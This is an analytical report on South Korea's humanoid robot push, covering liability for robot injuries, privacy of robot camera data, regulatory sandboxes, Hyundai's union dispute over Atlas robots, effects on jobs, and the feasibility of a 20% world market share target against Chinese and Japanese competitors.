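Under the Product Liability Act, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was not careless. An injured worker's lawyer could point to a broken gear as the defect, but a trained AI model may miss a crouching person once in 100,000 times without any broken part or wrong line of code. To prove a design defect, the lawyer would have to show that the manufacturer passed over a reasonable alternative, such as a second sensor at knee height.

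Courts can presume a defect if the product was in normal use, the cause of the accident lay within the maker's exclusive control, and such accidents do not normally happen without a defect. The second condition is hard to meet here because the factory removed the fence and another company updated the model.

The Product Liability Act may not apply to the model developer, because it covers movable goods and it is unclear whether a model sent over the internet counts as one. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software, including AI. In South Korea, the worker might have to prove that the developer was negligent, which is difficult without the developer's training and test records. Suing the robot maker would be easier, and the maker could then try to recover the money from the developer.

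If a court holds several companies liable for the same injury, the worker can generally collect the full amount from any of them. This protects the worker, but a small robot maker might have to pay first and spend years recovering the other companies' shares. The companies could prevent some disputes over these shares by fixing them in their contracts in advance. A recorder that saved the camera images, the robot's commands and the version of its model would also help, because all four companies could then check what the robot had detected.

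The Asia Business Daily's *Ecosystem Over Technology...Urgent Need for Regulatory Reform in Physical AI* reports that the safety and product liability Acts were both written for human-operated machines and do not fit humanoids well. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets duties such as risk management for "high-impact" AI in fields like health care and transport, but does not specify who compensates an injured factory worker.

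In November 2023 a much simpler machine, a robot arm at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Gyeongsang, killed a technician who was checking its sensor. The arm crushed him, apparently because it failed to distinguish him from a box of peppers.

### Cameras and personal data

A humanoid films people whenever it works near them, and developers want to keep the recordings to train its next model. The Asia Business Daily reports that under the Personal Information Protection Act, companies must process such video so that nobody in it can be identified. They must then check the result, and the cost grows with the amount of data.

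Software can blur faces automatically, but it misses some. If robots in public bodies recorded 425,000 hours of video a year, with one face appearing each minute, software that blurred 99.9% of them would leave about 25,500 visible. Blurring can also remove something the robot needs to learn, such as where a person is looking before stepping into its path.

Video used to train a factory robot to fit a hose also shows how long each worker takes to do it. Employees may doubt that they can safely refuse when their employer asks to film them. A separate law on workplace councils requires employers with 30 or more workers to consult employee representatives about monitoring equipment. A promise not to use training videos for discipline or performance reviews would probably do more to win workers' trust than better blurring of the videos.

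### What a regulatory sandbox allows

South Korea has had regulatory sandboxes since 2019. A company can ask which rules apply to its product, and officials have 30 days to answer. If a rule forbids the product or does not fit it, the company can apply for an exemption to run a limited trial. While the government writes permanent rules, the company can also get a temporary permit to sell a product it has shown to be safe. Exemptions and permits normally last up to two years and can be extended once.

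A company with a sandbox permit is still liable. It must take out insurance or make an equivalent arrangement, and if someone is hurt, it has to prove that it was not at fault. In the car-parts factory, a permit could allow the robot to work without a fence, under conditions such as a lower speed, but the companies would still have to compensate the worker.

Delivery robots are the best precedent. In 2019 Robotis, the actuator maker, got permission to test them on pavements in Seoul, which the ordinary rules did not allow. After further trials, the government changed the law in 2023 to let certified robots use pavements, and required their operators to carry insurance. Regulators also let some developers train delivery robots on unblurred video under security conditions. The general law came about four years after the first permit, and the government wants industrial humanoids on sale in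 2028.

The June announcement promised new regulatory sandboxes for physical AI, but Theresia does not report which rules the government would suspend in them. Daegu's planned safety certification centre and the faster permits in the region's robot complex could help companies get robots approved, but neither changes who is liable for an accident.

### Rules first or experience first?

Experts interviewed by The Asia Business Daily disagree about how much regulation humanoid robots need before companies use them. Yoo Seunghoon, an energy professor at Seoul National University of Science and Technology, wants a full safety certification system and new liability insurance for accidents caused by an AI's decisions. But Yoo would let companies do anything the rules did not specifically forbid, and would have the government suspend privacy, radio and traffic laws in special test zones.

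Lee Byungheon, a business professor at Kwangwoon University, thinks it is unrealistic to settle certification and liability in advance. Lee would allow limited commercial use through sandboxes and base permanent rules on the cases that follow. Yang Junseok, an economist at Catholic University, also favours more trials, provided that companies accept civil liability and have insurance.

Limited use would provide the accident records that insurers need to set premiums, but a small trial provides little evidence about rare accidents. If the 200 humanoids budgeted for production sites worked for a year without injuring anyone, engineers could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below 1.5 injuries per 100 robots a year. A factory with 100 such robots could still have an injury in most years.

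The government could combine the two approaches. It could introduce standard insurance and a system for reporting accidents and near misses before a complete liability law is ready, and these measures would make the first trials more useful. Laboratory tests would still have to cover the rarest and worst failures, so that dangers such as a humanoid falling are understood before they kill someone.

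### The Hyundai union and Atlas

On 22 January 2026, less than three weeks after Hyundai unveiled the production version of Atlas, the company's South Korean union warned of "employment shocks" in an internal letter. The union told members that "not a single robot using new technology" would enter the workplace without an agreement between union and management (ARY News, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026).

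The union believed the robots were "aimed at cutting labor costs", as The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor union warns against humanoid robot deployment* (2026) reported. It argued that staffing a job around the clock takes three workers, at about 100 million won a year each, whereas a robot costs little to run once the company has bought it. The union also objected to Hyundai moving production to its American plant, according to The Free Press Journal's *Hyundai Motor Labour Union Vows To Block Humanoid Robots Without Prior Approval*. This objection matters because Atlas will start in Georgia, where the South Korean union has no members and cannot block it.

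In the January announcement, published by Boston Dynamics (2026), Hyundai described robots that would "assist and collaborate with" people. It wants Atlas to take over risky work and reduce physical strain, according to Just Auto. A robot that lifts heavy parts could do both and still leave the factory needing fewer people, so Hyundai's answer does not address the union's main fear.

President Lee responded on 29 January by comparing resistance to robots with the destruction of machines during the Industrial Revolution, and said that people could not avoid the "giant cart" rolling towards them. He also suggested that the union was taking a bargaining position and did not expect to keep every robut out. The union's position in June partly supported that reading. It was seeking job protection when more than 86% of members voted to allow a strike, as Lee (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union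 set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*.

Workers who keep their jobs can still lose income to robots. Hyundai has paid production staff by the hour for nearly 60 years, so they lose overtime pay when a robot takes over evening or weekend work. The company and its workers were discussing monthly salaries in July for this reason, according to Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026).

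### What a union can bargain over

The amended Trade Union Act, commonly called the Yellow Envelope Act, took effect on 10 March 2026. It allows disputes over management decisions that affect working conditions. Employers feared that unions could now strike against almost any investment, so the labour ministry issued a guideline on 3 September. Shin & Kim summarise how it treats new technology:

| Subject | Must the employer bargain? |
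|---|---|
| The decision to introduce AI or robots | No |
| Transfers to other jobs because of restructuring | Yes, once the plans are concrete |
| Measures to protect jobs | Yes, once the plans are concrete |
| Changes to working hours | Yes, once the plans are concrete |
| Safety measures for new ways of working | Yes, once the plans are concrete |

An employer therefore does not have to bargain over a demand to keep robots out of a factory, as the lawyer 김상유 (2026) explains in *AI 도입, 노조와 어디까지 교섭해야 하나*. If robots reduce three shifts to two or eliminate a particular job, the union can demand talks about the change. It can do so only once the employer is preparing or has adopted a staffing plan, or has announced transfers or redundancies, not when job losses are merely possible.

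Under this guideline, Hyundai could decide to put Atlas in its Ulsan plant without bargaining, but it could hardly use many robots there without moving workers. Shin & Kim suspect that the guideline will only postpone disputes until workers are moved. A later strike could be worse for a company, which would already have paid for the robots.

Unions and employers both dislike the guideline. 박 (2026), in *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만…노동계·경제계 모두 "불만*, reports that the Federation of Korean Trade Unions wants the ministry to withdraw it, mainly because it also excludes bonuses tied to a share of profits. The Korea Enterprises Federation objects that disputes over transfers could leave an expensive new plant idle. Courts may also disagree with the ministry, since a guideline is not law.

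Hyundai's collective agreement could give its union more power than the law does. South Korean press accounts describe a long-standing clause under which a joint committee of managers and union representatives decides on new technology that affects jobs. If the clause covers Atlas, the union has a basis in the contract for demanding prior agreement. The law on workplace councils requires employers to consult workers about new machinery but gives workers no veto.

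Under the amended Act, a company can also count as an employer of a subcontractor's workers if it controls their working conditions in practice, and it may then have to bargain with them. According to 김상유, this could happen if a large company's AI system directly determines the tasks, methods or hours of a supplier's workers. Shipyards employ many subcontracted welders, so a shipbuilder that used software to assign work across the whole yard might have to negotiate with a second union.

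### The 2026 strikes and settlement

The guideline came two days too late to affect Hyundai's wage talks, which had begun on 6 May. The union held 15 strikes totalling 60 hours between 13 July and 21 August, according to 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*. The last was its first full-day strike in ten years.

Robots were one of several causes of the Hyundai Motor strike on 15 July. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026), an account published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, describes it as the first strike over humanoids in the world's car industry. But 최 lists pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers as the main disputes and does not mention robots. The union's national confederation also held a general strike that day. The Investor does count job security in the face of AI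 and robots among the key issues, so calling the Hyundai stoppage "a strike over Atlas" is an exaggeration with some basis in fact.

Hyundai lost about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales to the strikes, by industry estimates. The company put its lost sales at more than 1 trillion won, according to *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026). These figures overstate the lost profit, and the company can make up some of the sales later. Even so, a dispute over robots could easily cost more than the robots save in their first years.

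On 25 August the two sides reached a deal. Its main terms were:

- a rise of 100,000 won in monthly basic pay
- a bonus of 400% of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won, and 15 Hyundai shares
- 500 new production workers, 200 of them in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028
- a retirement age of 65 instead of 60, if the law changes

Hyundai and its union accepted that physical AI was essential to the company's survival and promised to manage the change together. Hyundai also agreed to share information about new technology openly. The terms reported by The Investor include neither a union veto nor a limit on the number of robots. The union therefore softened its position from January, when it had demanded agreement before any robot arrived, but it did not approve Atlas for any South Korean plant.

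권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, describe the deal as a compromise between the speed of automation and job security. According to 아이뉴스24's *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의* (2026), Hyundai is rebuilding its Plant 1 and another production line, and many workers will have to move, so Hyundai and its union will soon have to apply the deal to real transfers.

Members approved the deal with 61.55% of the votes cast, as Choi (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*. The yes votes came from 48.4% of the full membership. The negotiators postponed a dispute over regular bonuses to the 2027 talks, where the union can also seek firmer terms on robots a year before Atlas starts work in Georgia. Hyundai plans to extend Atlas to other countries by 2030.

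Kia reached its own tentative deal the same day without a strike. In a separate accord on safety and job security, its union and managers promised to respond jointly to industrial change. The wording is general, but it suggests that robots need not cause a long stoppage when the two sides can agree on pay.

### What robots have done to Korean jobs

South Korea more than doubled its robot density between 2015 and 2024, from 531 to 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Manufacturing employment fell only slightly over the same period, from about 4.6 million to just under 4.5 million, according to the national labour force survey, which defines manufacturing workers more broadly than the robot density figures do. Robots did not cause a collapse in factory jobs, but these totals do not show how many people factories would have hired without them.

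Economists try to measure how robots affect jobs and wages by comparing industries or regions that added many robots with ones that added few. Bank of Korea researchers found in 2021 that employment and real wages grew somewhat more slowly in South Korean industries where robot use rose faster. Such comparisons can mislead. For example, if companies buy robots because they cannot find workers, the shortage would explain both the robots and the slow job growth.

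Studies abroad disagree about the wider effect. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007 and found that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. At the German rate, the plan's 1,000 robots a year would remove 2,000 South Korean manufacturing jobs annually, or about 0.04% of the total in the labour force survey. These studies all cover conventional industrial robots, so they are an uncertain guide to humanoids that can move from one task to another.

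The government argues that robots will mostly fill labour shortages. The industry ministry's robot strategy of December 2023, which Hwawoo (2023) summarises, already presented robots as a response to the falling working-age population. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing workforces have adopted more robots, which supports part of this argument. The argument is also convincing for shipyard welding and for dusty parts factories where new workers leave within two months.

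It is much less convincing for Hyundai, which has no trouble attracting workers. When the company hired production staff in 2023 for the first time in ten years, applicants overwhelmed its recruitment website. Hyundai's vacancies come from retirement, and the company can choose whether to fill them with people or robots.

The union had about 42,500 members when it voted on the 2025 wage deal and 39,638 a year later. At that rate it would lose about 5,700 more over the next two years, while the August deal provides for 500 new workers. If most of the fall is due to retirement, Hyundai could replace thousands of workers with robots without dismissing anyone. Dauth and colleagues found a similar pattern in Germany, where existing workers largely kept their jobs but young people had fewer chances to enter manufacturing. Young people who have not yet been hired are not union members and cannot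 vote on a wage deal.

A higher retirement age would weaken the government's argument further. If the National Assembly raised it to 65, fewer Hyundai workers would retire in the years when the company wants to extend its use of Atlas robots beyond the United States, leaving fewer vacancies for robots to fill.

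## The target of 20% of the world humanoid market

The South Korean government wants to raise the country's share of the world humanoid market from 1% to 20%. It has not said by when, or whether it will measure that share by the number of robots or by revenue. Korean companies have not announced enough production to make 20% of all humanoids in 2030. They might get closer to 20% of revenue, because Korean humanoids cost much more than the average Chinese one.

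### What the government promised

*김정관 “AI로봇 기업 30곳 육성…휴머노이드 시장 점유율 20% 목표”* (손, 2026) reports that industry minister Kim Jung-kwan announced the target at the June briefing, along with a plan to develop more than 30 specialist AI robot companies. It gives the current share as 1%, without a source. The Next Web dates the 1% to 2025 and says the share is to rise to 20% "over time". Several of the plan's other robot goals are for 2030, so that is a reasonable year to test, but the government has not promised 20% by then.

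The starting figure of 1% is plausible. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, Counterpoint about 16,000 and IDC about 18,000. One percent of those totals is 130 to 180 robots, which a few small Korean makers could have delivered. Counterpoint estimated that global humanoid revenue passed $500 million that year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Explosive Growth in the Humanoid Market... MOTIE Reviews Strategies with Robot Companies*. One percent of that is about $5 million, enough for roughly 50 humanoids at the government's budgeted price of 150 million won each.

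Whether market share is measured by robots sold or by revenue matters much more at 20%. Counterpoint's two figures imply an average price of about $31,000, while the price of 150 million won is about $98,000. If those prices held, South Korea could earn 20% of world revenue by selling only about 6% of the robots.

### How many humanoids companies are shipping

World humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in a year, from about 5,100 in the first half of 2025 to 19,100 in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). In the first half of 2026, AgiBot of Shanghai shipped about 8,400 and Unitree of Hangzhou about 5,900. Together they had about three-quarters of the market.

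Other counts for the same six months are higher. Most of those in the table come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The IDC total is China's shipments divided by its share of global shipments, both from TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026).

| Who counted | Humanoids, January to June 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
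| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint | More than 22,000 | World |
| IDC | About 24,400 | World |
| China's Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 | Chinese makers only |

Unitree's 2025 results show how such gaps arise. The company reported building more than 6,500 humanoids and shipping more than 5,500, while Omdia put its shipments at about 4,200. Unitree also excluded two-armed robots on wheels, which some other counts include. An industry association also has a reason to choose a broad definition, since a large total makes its members look successful. The definition matters for South Korea too, because a count of walking robots would exclude Rainbow Robotics' RB-Y1 and LG's CLOiD, which both have wheels.

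The counts also differ on China's share. Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 97% of shipments to Chinese makers, which leaves fewer than 600 robots for all other makers. If IDC's 77.9% also referred to Chinese makers, the others would have shipped about 5,400. IDC may instead have counted robots delivered to customers in China. That would fit better with Smart Analytics Global's estimate that China accounts for more than 85% of world demand, reported in China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026).

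If Chinese makers have 97% of the market, the third-largest country can have at most 1.5%, because the second-largest has at least half of the remaining 3%. South Korea could therefore come third in humanoids with little more than its present share. The government's top-three goal covers AI robots in general, but if measured by humanoid market share, it is far easier to reach than the 20% target.

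China's share of demand makes the 20% target even harder to reach. If customers in China keep buying 85% of the world's humanoids, South Korean companies would have only 15% of the market even if they supplied every customer elsewhere. To reach 20%, they would have to sell a lot of robots in China, or demand in other countries would have to grow much faster than Chinese demand.

### What 20% would take in 2030

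TechNode also reports a forecast of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. It does not name the forecaster, but it is probably Smart Analytics Global, whose count for the first half of 2026 matches TechNode's. Goldman Sachs predicted about 250,000 shipments for 2030 in a report from early 2024. The South Korean government seems to have used that report before. According to Wowtale, then industry minister Ahn Duk-geun forecast a $38 billion market in 2035 at the launch of the K-Humanoid Alliance in 2025, the same number Goldman Sachs had published.

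| | Goldman Sachs | Smart Analytics Global (probable) |
|---|---|---|
| World shipments in 2030 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Robots needed for 20% | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Share from the plan's 1,000 robots a year | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Share from Saemangeum, if it made 30,000 humanoids | 12% | 6% |
| Share from Saemangeum and Hyundai's American plant, at 30,000 each | 24% | 12% |

Only one combination in the table reaches 20%. It requires the lower forecast to be right, two Hyundai plants to run near full capacity, Saemangeum to make no wearable robots, and the government to count Atlas robots built in the United States as Korean. Samsung could add to the total, but it has not announced how many humanoids it will make in Gumi.

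The Goldman Sachs forecast of 250,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 now looks low. If the world ships 60,000 in 2026, shipments would need to grow by only 43% a year to reach it, and they have just grown by more than 270%. Forecasts this far ahead are weak evidence anyway. Tesla's goal for its Optimus humanoid is a million a year, twice the higher forecast for the whole world, according to *휴머노이드 양산 시대, 韓 부품 생태계·파운데이션 모델 선점해야* (설, 2026).

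South Korea would have to multiply its output of humanoid robots by 3.7 every year to go from about 150 in 2025 to 100,000 in 2030. The world market has just grown at that rate, but from a small base and mostly in one country. Even making 50,000 in 2030 would require output to more than triple every year.

The target would be less extreme if it were measured in revenue. Counterpoint expects world revenue of $4.4 billion, apparently in 2027, and 20% of that would be $880 million. Korean companies could earn that by selling about 9,000 humanoids at the price in the government's budget. The 1,000 a year in the plan would bring in about 2% of world revenue. But average prices will probably fall as production grows, and Korean makers may not be able to keep charging three times as much as their competitors.

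### China's production hubs

Kim Jung-kwan's warning about Chinese regional hubs fits the company figures. AgiBot and Unitree are based about 160 kilometres apart, in a region full of electronics and car-parts suppliers. Another large maker, UBTech, is in Shenzhen, the centre of China's electronics industry, and plans to be able to make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year by 2027. When a knee joint overheats in testing, an engineer in one of these hubs can visit the motor supplier, agree on a change and test a new part within days.

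China Money Network reports that Chinese suppliers now provide more than 90% of the key parts for China's humanoids. That is twice South Korea's domestic share. China also has over 400 humanoid models, more than half the world total. Many will probably fail, but they give parts makers far more customers than South Korea's few robot companies can.

AgiBot made its 15,000th robot less than three months after its 10,000th, though that total may include machines other than humanoids. At that pace, the company would take under three weeks to make 1,000 robots, the number South Korea wants to put to work each year.

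The Chinese state helps the country's humanoid makers at several stages. In June 2026, ministries started a programme to train humanoids in real workplaces. New customs codes simplify the export of some types of robot, and a Chinese insurer has begun to cover AgiBot's exports, which reduces the company's loss if a foreign customer fails to pay. Private investors also provide money. Unitree expected to raise 6.1 billion yuan (about 1.4 trillion won) from its stock market listing in August. By comparison, the South Korean state plans to spend 2.3 trillion won on its entire humanoid industry over four years.

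In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree advertised its G1 humanoid from $16,000 and the smaller R1 from $5,900. The South Korean government's budget for one Korean humanoid would buy six basic G1s. But the G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and can lift only a few kilograms, so it could not do the work Hyundai plans for Atlas. A fair comparison would be between robots that can do the same factory job for the same number of hours, but makers rarely publish the figures needed to make it.

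American companies also intend to compete on price. Elon Musk has set a target price of $20,000 for Tesla's Optimus robot, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI gets physical* (2025). Hwang Jung-hoon of the Korea Electronics Technology Institute, a state-backed laboratory, puts the robot's hardware cost at $50,000 to $60,000. If he is right, Tesla would have to cut that cost by about two-thirds to break even on the parts at Musk's price.

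### Japan wants the same third place

Japan's 2026 AI robotics strategy aims to make the country a "third pole" beside the United States and China, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. South Korea, which aims to be in the top three, is in effect competing for the same position. Japan wants more than 30% of the world market and 20 trillion yen of business by 2040.

Japan also wants about 10 million AI robots in use in the country by 2040. That means adding an average of about 700,000 a year, not counting replacements. South Korea's largest comparable commitment is to supply 15,000 robots to public bodies by 2030. But Japan's target covers all kinds of AI robots, including ones that clean floors or inspect bridges, not only humanoids.

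The Japanese programme has targets for 18 fields, including shipbuilding, small-batch manufacturing, nursing care and farming. The government will start with eight kinds of work that suit many types of robot, such as inspection, carrying, cleaning, stacking goods and welding. Public bodies are to place steady orders for robots for disaster response, construction and defence. Japan also plans a centre with mock factories and disaster sites, where companies can test robots and use the recordings to improve their AI.

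Much of this, including the data factories, safety certificates and government purchases, resembles the South Korean plan. Japan starts with a much stronger robot industry and may also have a national robot model sooner. An industry association, AIRoA, is due to release a test version around June 2027 that anyone can download. Korean companies could use it, so this part of the Japanese programme might help them as well as their competitors.

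### Why South Korea might catch up

South Korea's best argument is that its robot makers can start with demanding customers nearby. Suppose a Korean factory humanoid costs 150 million won, a Chinese one costs 90 million, and both last five years. The Chinese robot saves 12 million won a year, or about 230,000 won a week. One more production stop each week than the Korean robot, costing more than that, would wipe out the saving. A maker that can test its robot in Samsung or LG plants and send an engineer the same day has a good chance of winning on reliability.

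There is little evidence yet that Korean humanoids are more reliable, and the M.AX pilots that could provide it are still few. Digital Today's *MOTIE says MAX alliance expands to 1300 participants* reports that in March 2026 the industry ministry planned to increase them to 30 sites. The ministry's goal is more than 100 pilots by 2027. Chinese makers are gaining industrial experience too. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of world shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50% a year earlier, although "commercial" can include robots that greet visitors or perform at events.

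Hwang argues that neither American nor Chinese robots meet the car industry's standards for safety and reliability. He also counts private factory data as a Korean and Japanese strength, but China has plenty of its own.

Batteries give South Korea a small advantage. Digital Today reports that LG Energy Solution is taking part in a humanoid project led by KIST, a state research institute in Seoul, with a total investment of 50.4 billion won from 2026 to 2030. Involving a battery maker from the start could help engineers fit more energy into a robot's narrow body, but it will do little to reduce the robot's price. Tesla's early Optimus design had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery, which would cost only about $250 at car battery prices. Even 100,000 such robots would need only as much battery capacity as about 3,300 electric cars.

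Chips help even less with competition between robot makers. South Korea leads in memory, but Samsung and SK sell memory to customers around the world, and LG's robot relies on an Nvidia computer. Korean chips for running AI inside robots could change this if they used less power or cost less, but their makers would first have to win customers from Nvidia.

Security concerns could matter more. In 2025 independent researchers published a flaw that let attackers take over several Unitree models by Bluetooth, and another team found that the company's G1 sent data to servers in China without informing its user. Members of the US Congress called for restrictions on Unitree. A shipyard that builds warships, or a chip plant with secret processes, has good reason to avoid a camera-equipped robot with such problems. The reported Chinese cuts in robot exports could also push foreign buyers towards other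 suppliers.

There is little sign so far that these reasons for caution have reduced Chinese sales. Even Korean humanoid researchers mainly use Chinese robots. American buyers who want to avoid Chinese robots can also choose Tesla or Figure, so their concerns help South Korea mostly through Boston Dynamics. That company is Korean-owned but builds its robots in the United States.

### Cost, scale and a late start

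Manufacturing costs usually fall as a company gains experience. If they fell by 15% each time total output doubled, a maker that had built 15,000 robots would have costs about half those of one that had built 1,000. Chinese companies are still gaining experience, so Korean makers have to match costs that keep falling. Government orders can help Korean makers build their first few thousand robots, but reaching 20% of the market would require customers who pay full price.

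South Korea also started late. Its first industrial humanoids are due on sale in 2028, three years after AgiBot and Unitree began selling theirs in the thousands. Kim Seong-yeol, a senior industry ministry official, acknowledged in March that China had gone from catching up in robots and AI to pulling ahead.

When the K-Humanoid Alliance began in April 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Official Launch of K-Humanoid Alliance* described South Korea's investment and number of experts as "absolutely insufficient". The plan then was to spend just over 1 trillion won of public and private money by 2030. The state alone now intends to spend more than twice that, which weakens the criticism somewhat, but the shortage of experienced engineers will take longer to fix.

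Parts makers are eager to join but have few large customers. In early survey results that Park Seung-wook of the Korea Automotive Technology Institute presented in October, 71% of responding car-parts companies planned to enter robotics within three years. 유효정 (2026) complains in a column on the survey, *휴머노이드, 줄 설 곳이 없다*, that the country has no factory, leader or overall design for suppliers to work with. A supplier cannot sensibly build an actuator production line for a humanoid whose maker has not fixed the joint sizes or promised an order.

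These companies may do better by selling to foreign robot makers. Hwang estimates that actuators make up 70% of the hardware cost of an Optimus, or $35,000 to $42,000 per robot. At that price, supplying all the actuators for 50,000 American humanoids would bring in about $2 billion, the same as selling about 20,000 complete Korean humanoids at the government's budget price. Hwang believes American makers need Korean and Japanese parts, although Morgan Stanley's cost estimates suggest that these makers depend at least as much on cheap Chinese parts. If Korean suppliers won those orders, South Korea could build a large robot business, but the sales would not count toward its share of the humanoid market.
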